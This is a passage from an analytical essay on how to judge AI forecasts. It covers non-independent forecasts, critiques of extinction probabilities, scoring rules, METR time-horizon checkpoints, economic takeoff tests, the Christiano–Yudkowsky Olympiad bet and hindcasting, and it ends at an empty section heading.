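If ten forecasters who read the same study all predict automation, a reader learns only that the study almost certainly found a large speed-up. The combined ratio cannot be higher than the study's own 3, so she should be 50% sure. If she treated the forecasters as independent, she would multiply ten ratios of 2.2 together, get about 3,000, and end up 99.9% sure. Hearing from ten people still helps, because it rules out the possibility that one of them misread the study. An eleventh would add almost nothing, but a second study with different data could add a lot.

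AI forecasts that agree are often not independent. The AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when SAR would arrive and got dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but two of the methods used figures about Anthropic, so anything unusual about how that company works could shift both results. The scenario *AI 2027* is a clearer case, because Lifland told AXRP that its overall timeline was similar to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when writing began. Treating the scenario and Kokotajlo's estimate from that time as two reasons to expect an early date would count the same opinion twice.

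Forecasters also copy each other, sometimes without noticing. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a well-known thinker who guesses 5% for a new risk. Other people read the guess and settle near it, and soon 5% is the moderate position. If the thinker had said 0.1%, that could have become the moderate position instead.

### The case against extinction probabilities

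In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known argument that some AI forecasts have no value as evidence. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction, by deduction or by her own judgement, and that all three fail for the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

An inductive estimate uses the frequency of similar past events. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of a **reference class** of similar drivers. No single class is correct, since the insurer could use drivers in the same city or drivers of the same age, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which is good enough for insurance. Choosing a class is harder for political events. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro,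 and the psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

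A deductive estimate uses a trusted model of how the event would come about. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids this way, even though no one has seen such an impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how frequency falls with size, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have assumed that AGI needs about as many computations as a human brain, but this assumption is much less certain than asteroid physics and doesn't cover loss of control.

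That leaves judgement, and estimates based on it vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, then gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
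| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The forecasts of an expert at the high end and a superforecaster at the low end differ by a factor of at least 100. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. The participants' written reasons were mostly scenarios, such as an AI that persuades people to give it control of critical systems, rather than quantitative models.

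Such numbers can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the same probability as a percentage, and their median was 2%. In a follow-up, which titotal quotes, it first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. A number that changes this much with how the question is asked carries almost no information about AI, though superforecasters may not be as easily swayed as these members of the public.

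Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the errors mostly go in one direction. People often become AI researchers because they think AI will change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that were already worried about extinction. If someone's estimate mainly reflects what she believed when she joined the field, she would have given the same estimate whatever the truth was, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

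### Why scores hardly detect an exaggerated small risk

People might still trust a forecaster who can't explain her numbers if she has often been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an event unlike anything in the past. Exaggerating small risks also hardly affects a forecaster's score. A third problem is that the outcome of a long-range forecast comes too late to be used for scoring. Organisers can instead reward forecasters for predicting each other's answers, but that doesn't solve the first two problems.

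They show this with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G answer two different sets of questions. In both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G says 1% even when the true probability is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before there was a 95% chance that F's average score was better.

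The numbers are so large partly because G's floor changes only one forecast in a hundred. Under the Brier score, stating 1% when the true probability is p worsens his score by an average of (0.01 − p)², which never exceeds 0.0001. Luck, meanwhile, can move even a perfect forecaster's score on a single question by several tenths. Averaging reduces the effect of luck only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so if the gap between F and G were ten times smaller, detecting it would take a hundred times as many forecasts.

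If ε is the floor, the average gap over all questions is proportional to ε² for the logarithmic score and ε³ for the Brier score. The number of forecasts needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it is proportional to 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε = 0.01, that is on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the first and a trillion for the second. A fuller formula puts the number needed for 95% confidence at about 5.4 times the variance of a single score, divided by the square of the gap. The variance is 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.04 for the Brier score, which gives even larger numbers.

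| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap on events below 1% | 0.0025 | 0.000033 |
| Average gap over all events | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's order of magnitude | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Forecasts from each, by the fuller formula | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Questions needed if F and G answer the same ones | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |

The last row shows how much the results depend on giving F and G different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores are identical on 99% of them, so luck cancels out on those questions. If the organisers ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand questions are enough. A forecaster who says 1% for events with a true probability of one in a million is even easier to detect. If none of 299 such independent events happens, the probability of that result under her forecasts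 is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%.

So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable". But good results on a thousand questions about floods and bank failures would only show that a forecaster is careful with small probabilities. She could still be badly wrong about AI, so the lack of a reference class is the stronger part of their argument.

They also think that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Suppose a forecaster finds probabilities of 3%, 0.01% and one in a million equally plausible. She gets the best expected score by stating their average, about 1%, although two of the three are at least a hundred times lower. The average would also be the right number to use in deciding how much to spend on prevention, so this isn't necessarily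 a bias.

### Replies to the argument

The obvious reply is that ignorance about the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and add that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. They also recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high.

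Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, so they discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk and deliberately leave out why forecasters might underestimate it. They repeated in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". In May 2026 they wrote in their newsletter of the same name that precaution is sometimes warranted, but that restrictions need a stronger justification when nobody has yet demonstrated the harm. This is a reasonable view of when a state may use its power, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. Checking whether a forecast is true requires looking for errors in both directions.

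Others defend giving probabilities to one-off events. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Newspapers and officials contradicted each other, but the crowd's estimate rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. One success doesn't prove much, and forecasters could compare the situation with earlier wars and troop movements. Narayanan and Kapoor say there are no such comparisons for AI extinction. They accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but deny that anyone has good ones for extinction.

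Numbers also make it easier to find mistakes. Suppose someone puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI helps shut down the American power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. She can't be right about all three, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. No one could have caught this mistake if she had called the risk "negligible" and said that an attack would make her "more worried".

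Bayesians go further and say that we can't avoid probabilities, because every decision implies one. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 billion dollars and would halve the risk of a disaster that would cost 1,000 billion. It pays for itself if the risk is above 0.2%. If a government wants only to minimise expected losses but still rejects the measure, it is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if its ministers refuse to name a number.

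But a single decision shows only which side of 0.2% the government is on, and governments also care about legitimacy and the measure's side effects. A government may have to act on some probability, but that doesn't make any forecaster's probability trustworthy or mean that it is evidence. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* defends Bayesian methods in general but argues that a 15% probability of AI catastrophe differs in structure from the probability that a bridge collapses.

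### What carries over to capability dates and takeoff speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor exempt forecasts of AI capabilities from their argument. They count a good track record as evidence that a forecaster will do well in future, and new capability milestones arrive often enough for forecasters to build one. They worry more about what the milestones mean. In 2024, more than 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a combined probability of 96% to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they think exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers.

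The scoring problem is much smaller here, because the probabilities in forecasts about dates are usually well away from 0 and 1. If one forecaster keeps saying 60% when the true chance is 40%, and another says 40%, the better forecaster has a 95% chance of scoring higher after about 65 independent questions. AI milestones are not independent, so in practice it would take more than 65 questions, but far fewer than a trillion. The suspicion about who becomes a forecaster still applies, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join AI companies. However, if an expert is too optimistic about next year's capabilities, the error will be visible by the end of that year.

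Takeoff speeds are a mixed case. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the time between AGI and an AI that could produce a century of technological progress in one year if it controlled its own labs and factories. He gives a 25% chance that this will take less than 2 years, 50% less than 10, and 75% less than 50. None of these is a tail probability, so the floor in the thought experiment does not affect them. But nobody can build a track record of predicting takeoffs, and skill at predicting benchmark scores may not transfer.

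The choice of reference class also matters a lot for takeoff. The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares two feedback loops in which AI improved by practising. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades, tens of thousands of times longer, because mistakes on real roads are dangerous and developers had to expand their tests slowly. AI research resembles chess in that a computer can often check at once whether code works, but a large training run takes a long time and a lot of computing power. A forecaster could defend either comparison, and past events don't settle how much weight each one deserves.

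Narayanan and Kapoor also have to choose a reference class. They reject fast takeoff and expect AI to spread over decades. They say they assume AI is similar enough to electricity and other past technologies for the usual patterns to apply unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This is consistent with their 2024 essay, which rejected the industrial revolution as a guide to loss of control but not as a guide to the pace of economic change. However, "no fast takeoff" is also a forecast about something without precedent. They describe their predictions as a median outcome but gave no probability for a fast takeoff, so a reader can't tell whether they think it has a 20% chance or a 0.1% chance.

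They did make checkable predictions, for example that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, claims that events have already falsified these predictions or soon will. Even if that is right, it would count more against their view of human limits than against their view that new technology spreads slowly.

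Narayanan and Kapoor's account of what would change their minds is not entirely settled. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that self-improving AI would be no exception to the usual patterns. In November 2025, he and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. But a footnote in that essay quotes the pair's admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts to improve itself.

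Unlike extinction, dates and takeoff speeds have intermediate data, but such data help only if the rival views predict different results. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson pointed to average economic growth and unemployment below 5% as signs that AI was behaving like a normal technology. The joint essay had already stated, as common ground between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI would spread gradually through the economy until it could do virtually everything humans can. Average growth in 2026 is therefore about equally probable on either view, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

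## Finding early observations on which rival forecasts disagree

Average economic growth in 2026 was poor evidence about takeoff because people on both sides of the debate had expected it. A useful early test needs a result that only one side expects. If the two sides agree in advance on what would count as that result and when it must occur by, it is a **checkpoint**.

### Constructing a checkpoint

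The search starts with at least two views that people actually hold. A forecaster who writes down only her own view will easily find results that fit it, but most of them will fit her opponents' views as well. Each side then gives a probability that a particular result will occur by some date well before the main event, either by running a model or by judgement. It is better to ask opponents for their probabilities than to guess them, because people are tempted to attribute predictions to opponents that they would never make.

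If one forecast gives a result a 70% probability and its rival gives it 60%, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2 and the result is hardly worth waiting for. If the probabilities are 70% and 10%, the result favors the first forecast by a ratio of 7, and its absence favors the second by a ratio of 3 (90% divided by 30%).

A checkpoint also needs an exact definition, a named source and a date. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, reports that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, would like AI companies to disclose what fraction of the changes to their code AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. She prefers this measure to the share of code that AI writes, which chief executives like to announce. AI could write 90% of the code while humans still checked all of it, and a sceptic about takeoff could accept that. If AI both wrote and reviewed 90% of the changes, humans would play little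 part in the process.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell when a company reached a checkpoint, because companies tend to publish benchmark scores when they release a model. A company that kept its best model private could be well past a checkpoint that outsiders thought it had missed. Cotra suggests that companies publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

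### Two growth models and one measurement

Suppose two forecasters disagree about whether AI progress is accelerating. In Model A, the time horizon doubles every 4 months. In Model B, the first doubling also takes 4 months, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the next two take 3.6 and 3.24 months. The first n doublings in Model B take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. This total approaches 40 months as n grows, so the model implies an infinite time horizon at month 40. A forecaster can use Model B without believing this, since something would presumably break the pattern first, but the two forecasters still disagree about the months before then.

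| Months from start | Growth in Model A | Growth in Model B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8-fold | 10-fold | 1.3 |
| 18 | 23-fold | 51-fold | 2.3 |
| 24 | 64-fold | 415-fold | 6.5 |
| 30 | 181-fold | about 9,100-fold | 50 |

How soon observers can tell the models apart depends on how precise the measurements are. In January 2026, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper end is 2.3 times the estimate, and the gap between the models reaches that size after about 18 months. On METR's previous set of tasks, the upper end was 4.4 times the estimate, and the gap would have taken about 22 months to get that large. METR had increased the number of tasks that take a human at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, so better measurement can bring a checkpoint forward by several months.

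The interval also gives a rough likelihood ratio. Suppose the measurement error is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.4, which roughly matches METR's interval, and the forecasters know the starting value exactly. They agree to check whether measured growth is above the geometric mean of the two predictions. After 12 months, the chance of this is 63% under Model B and 37% under Model A, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.7. The ratio is about 5 after 18 months and about 100 after 24 months.

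Those ratios are too optimistic because they treat Model A's doubling time as exactly 4 months, when it is uncertain. METR's estimate for the period since 2023 was 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. If horizons double steadily every 107 days, they grow almost 11-fold in a year, which is as much as Model B predicts, so a single fast year could not show that progress was accelerating. After two years, the steady 107-day trend gives 113-fold growth and Model B gives 415-fold, a difference of a factor of 3.7. The forecasters would do better to take several measurements over the period and check whether the doubling time is shrinking.

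They must also agree on what to do if METR changes its tasks. On the old set, the horizon grew 16-fold between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, from 8.5 to 138 minutes. On the new set, it grew 59-fold, from 3.6 to 214 minutes. The revision increased the measured growth by a factor of 3.7, more than the difference between Models A and B at 18 months.

### When the measure reaches its ceiling

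A worse problem with this checkpoint is that by the time the two models differ enough to distinguish, both predict time horizons far longer than METR's January tasks can measure. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, Model A predicts a horizon of about 120 hours after 18 months and Model B predicts about 270 hours. The January set had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of them. The other times were estimates.

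METR warned in January that relatively few of its tasks were too hard for the latest models. METR can locate a 50% horizon only if the system fails at some tasks. If a system succeeds at almost everything, the estimate depends on a handful of hard tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. By May 2026 METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June it published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cautioned that they were not robust. Two forecasters who had bet on "METR's time horizon for the best model" could each have picked the value that favored her forecast.

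Ordinary benchmarks fail in a similar way when they saturate. Once the best systems solve nearly every problem, a much better system gets nearly the same score. Developers then replace the benchmark with a harder one, and the series ends just as the rival forecasts start to diverge. Forecasters can partly avoid this by using the 80% time horizon, which is shorter and so stays within the range of the tasks for longer, or a quantity without a maximum, such as research speed-up. They should at least calculate what each model predicts for the checkpoint date and check that the test can measure both values. If it can measure only the lower one, a result at or above the ceiling is still useful, provided that the slower model makes it unlikely.

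### World output as a test of takeoff

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that uses world economic output instead of AI benchmarks. According to AI Impacts, he defined takeoff as slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He added that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year and an eight-year doubling about 9%, while growth is now usually roughly 3%. Christiano expected slow takeoff in this sense because he thought someone would build a worse version of any powerful AI first, and that version would already have large effects.

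The test is precise, and statistical offices already publish the data. But Kokotajlo objected that world output is only loosely connected to what people want to know about takeoff. He cares about the point of no return, after which people can do little to reduce the risk from AI. An AI might win political power before it visibly affected growth, since taking over a government could need fewer factories and robots than transforming the economy. He also described a case that the test would misclassify. A government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, and the AI quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents. Because the AI is so expensive, output still takes four years to double, and the test classifies the takeoff as slow.

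Kokotajlo supported this with the example of European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but in his data world output was still growing at close to its old pace. A commenter replied that Britain's population had grown by about 0.4% a year between 1500 and 1700, far faster than in earlier periods, so the economic signs were visible in the leading countries. Kokotajlo agreed that the example was weaker than he had thought. He proposed judging takeoff by features such as whether smaller accidents give warning and whether many projects or only a few lead the field. These features are closer to what matters, but two people could watch the same takeoff and disagree about whether it had them.

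*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that gradual progress can fail Christiano's test too, because AI may be growing quickly from a very small share of the economy. A reply to that post, apparently by Christiano, gives a simple example in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from twice to four times human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1% of human output, so the total grew from about 1.01 times human output to twice human output over those four years. With some growth in human output, that is slightly more than a doubling, and takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the total grows by only about half in the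 four years before the first one-year doubling, plus any growth in human output, and takeoff counts as fast.

The reply raises its author's probability of fast takeoff, as defined by this test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. But he put nearly all of that probability on cases close to the boundary, and gave less than 10% to a really abrupt jump. A small change in someone's view of the future can therefore move their forecast from one side of the test to the other.

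The test is also weak as an early checkpoint. Sustained growth of 9% or 19% would be strong evidence for a slow takeoff, because people who expect an abrupt takeoff don't expect such growth. But until quite late, the absence of such growth is little evidence either way, because people who expect a slow takeoff in the 2030s don't expect it yet either.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

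In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) looked for signs that should appear before a singularity, which he took to be economic growth above 20% a year. In his model, computers and software can replace other inputs, including labour. If they do so easily enough, they make up a growing share of all inputs, and because they also help to produce more computers and software, growth speeds up without limit. Nordhaus derived several observable consequences from the model and compared them with American data.

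| What the model implies | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but about a century away at the current rate |
| The ratio of capital to output is rising ever faster | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive, but more than a century away |
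| Official statistics are hiding rapid productivity growth | Negative |

Nordhaus's attempt is better than most because he derived the signs from an explicit model and reported the failures along with the successes. His estimate of a century is the weak part, because he got it by extending the recent rise in capital's share, about half a percentage point a year, until it reached 80%. People who expect a takeoff think such trends will speed up once AI automates research, so a slow trend before that point is about equally likely on their view and on his. His results do count against the view that the acceleration was already under way in the 2010s. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion of the version published in 2021, made a similar judgement, accepting the tests as evidence against a singularity soon but saying they would still have given one a meaningful probability.

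The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates this work monthly with twelve indicators. It dropped three of Nordhaus's tests, two because good data are hard to get and the third, the ratio of capital to output, because the direction of the effect is unclear. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, but the lab thinks it could eventually fall as each machine produces more. An observation cannot test a view that predicts no particular direction.

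The lab fits a statistical model to each indicator's history up to 2019 and simulates what might have followed. It then labels recent data "mild" evidence of transformation if they reach the 80th percentile of the simulations, and "strong" evidence if they reach the 95th. On 1 July 2026, two indicators counted as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. Overall, the lab found no decisive evidence.

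If nothing unusual were happening and the simulations were right, each indicator would have a 20% chance of reaching at least "mild", so on average 2.4 of the twelve would do so. Six did. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the indicators overlap and both of the strong ones (capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of private business assets) have been rising for decades. The lab deliberately holds the trend flat after 2010, so the continuation of an earlier rise can count as evidence. The percentiles also show only how surprising the data would be without a transformation, which is half of a likelihood ratio. To complete the ratio, someone who expects a transformation has to say how likely the same data would be on her view.

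### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a much more abrupt takeoff, tried in 2021 to find a disagreement that would be settled soon. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which secondary-school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

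If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16 to 8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour, which Christiano called one bit of credit. If none did, the ratio would be 92 to 84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. Christiano also wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which would double the odds.

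In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that their AI had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) quotes the Olympiad's president confirming Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers.

Before the result, Christiano published his rules for settling the bet, and *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a copy of a prediction market on the question, preserves them. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough problems for gold. The system had to keep to the contest's time limits, and a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. Google's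 result met the main condition, so Yudkowsky won.

Some of the rules already covered a problem that the mathematician Terence Tao raised after the contest. He said that students who might not win bronze under normal conditions could reliably win gold if they had several days per problem, worked as a team or submitted only their best attempt. He declined to comment on any AI results whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance.

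Even so, the bet was ambiguous for years. Yudkowsky had said the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, but Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. Christiano said he would have given about 10% instead of 8% if companies had until December to attempt the 2025 problems. The source used to confirm a result could matter even more. A separate market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, would count a gold medal only if one of two named prize organisations confirmed it. Traders there were still paying a tenth of a cent for a "yes" share that would pay a dollar if an AI won.

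The result's implications for takeoff are less clear. A commenter on Christiano's post thought that doubling one's trust in Yudkowsky would be far too much and suggested a change of about 5%. Christiano agreed that a very small change was reasonable, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the Olympiad. His first guess had been much lower than 8%, and he raised it within a week after looking up old problems and medal thresholds, so his forecast depended partly on how well he knew the contest. He also wrote, before the result, that AI's progress in mathematics over the four years had been close to the 90th percentile of what he had expected. That longer record is probably better evidence than the medal.

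Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were also uninformative about current abilities, because the choice of problems was unlucky. An American team coach rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". In 2025 the AIs solved five problems rated between 5 and 25, but not the sixth problem, which was rated 50. Google's system had already solved a 30 in May. Almost any system that could solve a 25 but not a 50 would have got the same score, so people who had followed the field closely and disagreed about how good AI was at mathematics had no reason to change their minds. Christiano had separately given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and none did.

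Christiano and Yudkowsky settled for this bet because they could find no better one. Christiano wrote that they had found no clean disagreements "that would resolve before the end of days". In the comments someone, evidently Christiano, offered a bet that put a 25% chance on four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky could have won that bet early only if the world was already visibly close to ending.

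### Milestones and conditional trees

Another way to find checkpoints is to work backwards from the forecast. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt took Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027 and set out milestones that should come first. People can check these milestones before the predicted date, while there is still time to act.

Milestones of this kind usually test a forecast more severely when AI misses them. Suppose the forecast gives a 90% chance that AI will handle week-long engineering projects by a certain month, and a sceptic gives it 30%. Success would be three times as likely under the forecast as under the sceptic's view, while failure would be seven times as likely under the sceptic's view. Missing a milestone that must come before the forecast event is even stronger evidence against the forecast. But the sceptic may also expect AI to reach that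 milestone on time, in which case reaching it does not favour the forecast. Whoever draws up the list therefore has to ask the sceptics for their probabilities too.

The Forecasting Research Institute has used **conditional trees** to find informative questions. A forecaster gives her probability for the final event and names earlier events that would change it. She estimates how likely each earlier event is, and how likely the final event would be if that earlier event did or didn't happen. Each answer can branch into further questions.

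Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2035. She thinks there is a 30% chance that a study will find a research speed-up above 3 by the end of 2027. If it does, she would move to 68%, and otherwise she would drop to 28%. These numbers are consistent with her current forecast, because 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7 × 0.28 is 0.40. Learning the result would improve her expected Brier score on AGI from 0.24 to about 0.21. Suppose also that some spectacular event would move her to 90%, but she gives it only a 1% chance. Learning whether it happens would reduce her expected score by just 0.0025. People tend to name spectacular events when asked what would change their minds, so it is useful to calculate how much each observation would be expected to improve the forecast.

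A question can be very informative about AGI and still not settle a dispute. If two forecasters both give the speed-up finding a 30% chance, the result will change both their AGI forecasts, but it will not show whose view was better. It can do that only if they gave the finding different probabilities.

### Conditions, pauses and forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast of AI progress can affect the progress it describes. Investors who believe that superintelligence is two years away may fund the computing power that brings it closer. Governments and companies may respond to the same forecast by slowing down, which may make it wrong. The AI Futures Project's condition of no substantial deliberate slowdown allows for this, but two events in 2026 made it important to define that condition exactly. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training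 for two weeks. In September it suspended much of the remaining work on its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

The two-model example shows when a pause is long enough to matter. If horizons double every 4 months, losing two weeks leaves them about 8% lower than they would have been. That is far less than METR's measurement error and too small to justify cancelling a checkpoint. But a three-month pause can hide acceleration. In Model B, 15 months of work produce about as much growth as 18 months in Model A, so an observer who forgot about the pause would measure 23-fold growth at month 18 and wrongly conclude that progress was not accelerating.

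A condition should therefore specify which companies it covers, what counts as a pause, and how long a pause must last. For instance, two forecasters could agree to ignore pauses of less than a month and to postpone the checkpoint by the length of any longer pause that affects the developers of the three best models. This correction would be imperfect, since researchers can keep preparing experiments while training stops, and other companies may catch up. If a pause lasted more than a year, it would be more honest to void the checkpoint.

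A forecaster can also use a loosely written condition as an excuse. To prevent this, she can publish her probability of a slowdown and her forecasts with and without one. Suppose she gives a 60% chance of no slowdown, a 70% chance of SAR by the end of 2028 if there is no slowdown, and a 20% chance if there is one. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%. If companies do slow down, nobody can score the 70%, but they can still score the 60%, the 20% and the overall 50%.

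Voiding forecasts after a slowdown also biases the record. Companies are more likely to pause when their systems improve alarmingly fast. If evaluators discard those cases, the remaining ones are mostly periods when progress was slow enough that nobody intervened, and the people who predicted rapid progress will look worse than they should. A pause can itself be evidence, because a forecaster who expects AI systems to become dangerous soon will usually assign a higher probability to an emergency halt than one who expects slow, manageable progress. Both should record that probability before any halt occurs.

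## Running a model on past data

A forecaster who cannot wait for a checkpoint can test her model on events that have already happened. In a **hindcast**, she gives the model only data from before some past date and compares its forecasts with what happened next. Climate scientists routinely test their models this way.

### The procedure

The forecaster chooses a cut-off date, fits the model to the earlier data and records how far its forecasts are from the later data. She does the same for a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change, because small errors are little evidence for the model if a trivial rule does equally well. Then she repeats the test with other cut-offs, since the model might do well on any single one by luck.

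In the revised scores METR published in January 2026, the 50% time horizon is 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 model (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). Suppose the forecaster draws a straight line on a logarithmic chart from GPT-4 to the newest of these models available at her cut-off, then extends it to late November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

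| Cut-off | Forecast from the line | Forecast if nothing changes | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2025 | 178 minutes | 60 minutes | 320 minutes |
| End of April 2025 | 339 minutes | 121 minutes | 320 minutes |

The line beat the baseline both times, but moving the cut-off by two months nearly doubled its forecast. Someone who reported only the second row could claim an error of 6%. Both forecasts also fall inside METR's wide confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5. For a takeoff model, a straight line like this one would be the baseline, and the model's extra equations would have to make its forecasts more accurate than the line's.

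### Prediction and accommodation

A modeller could instead show only that her curve passes close to every point on the chart. Philosophers call fitting a theory to known results **accommodation**, and they have argued since the nineteenth century about whether predicting new results provides better evidence. The usual example in favour of prediction is Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. It organised about sixty known elements, but many chemists were more impressed when other scientists discovered gallium in 1875 and scandium in 1879, with roughly the properties he had predicted.

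One reason to prefer prediction is **overfitting**. A curve with as many adjustable numbers as there are data points can usually pass through all of them, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the curve is right. Suppose a measurement has ten possible results, and a rigid theory assigns the actual result a 50% chance. A modeller could adjust a more flexible theory to match any of the ten results, so before the measurement it assigned each a 10% chance. After the adjustment it fits perfectly, but the likelihood ratio still favours the rigid theory by 5 to 1.

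On the opposing view, it doesn't matter when anyone learned of a result, because the logical relation between theory and data stays the same. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. His theory had no adjustable number that he could have set to match the drift, so physicists were right to count the old observation as strong evidence.

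Both examples are consistent with the rule that known results can be good evidence for a theory if its author did not use them to build it. It can be hard to tell whether she did. A modeller may have chosen the type of curve, the starting date or the benchmark after looking at the whole chart, without realising how much the chart influenced her. Publishing a forecast before the events occur rules this out. A hindcast gives weaker protection because the modeller already knows the later data, even though she leaves them out when fitting the model.

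### Fifty-three technologies

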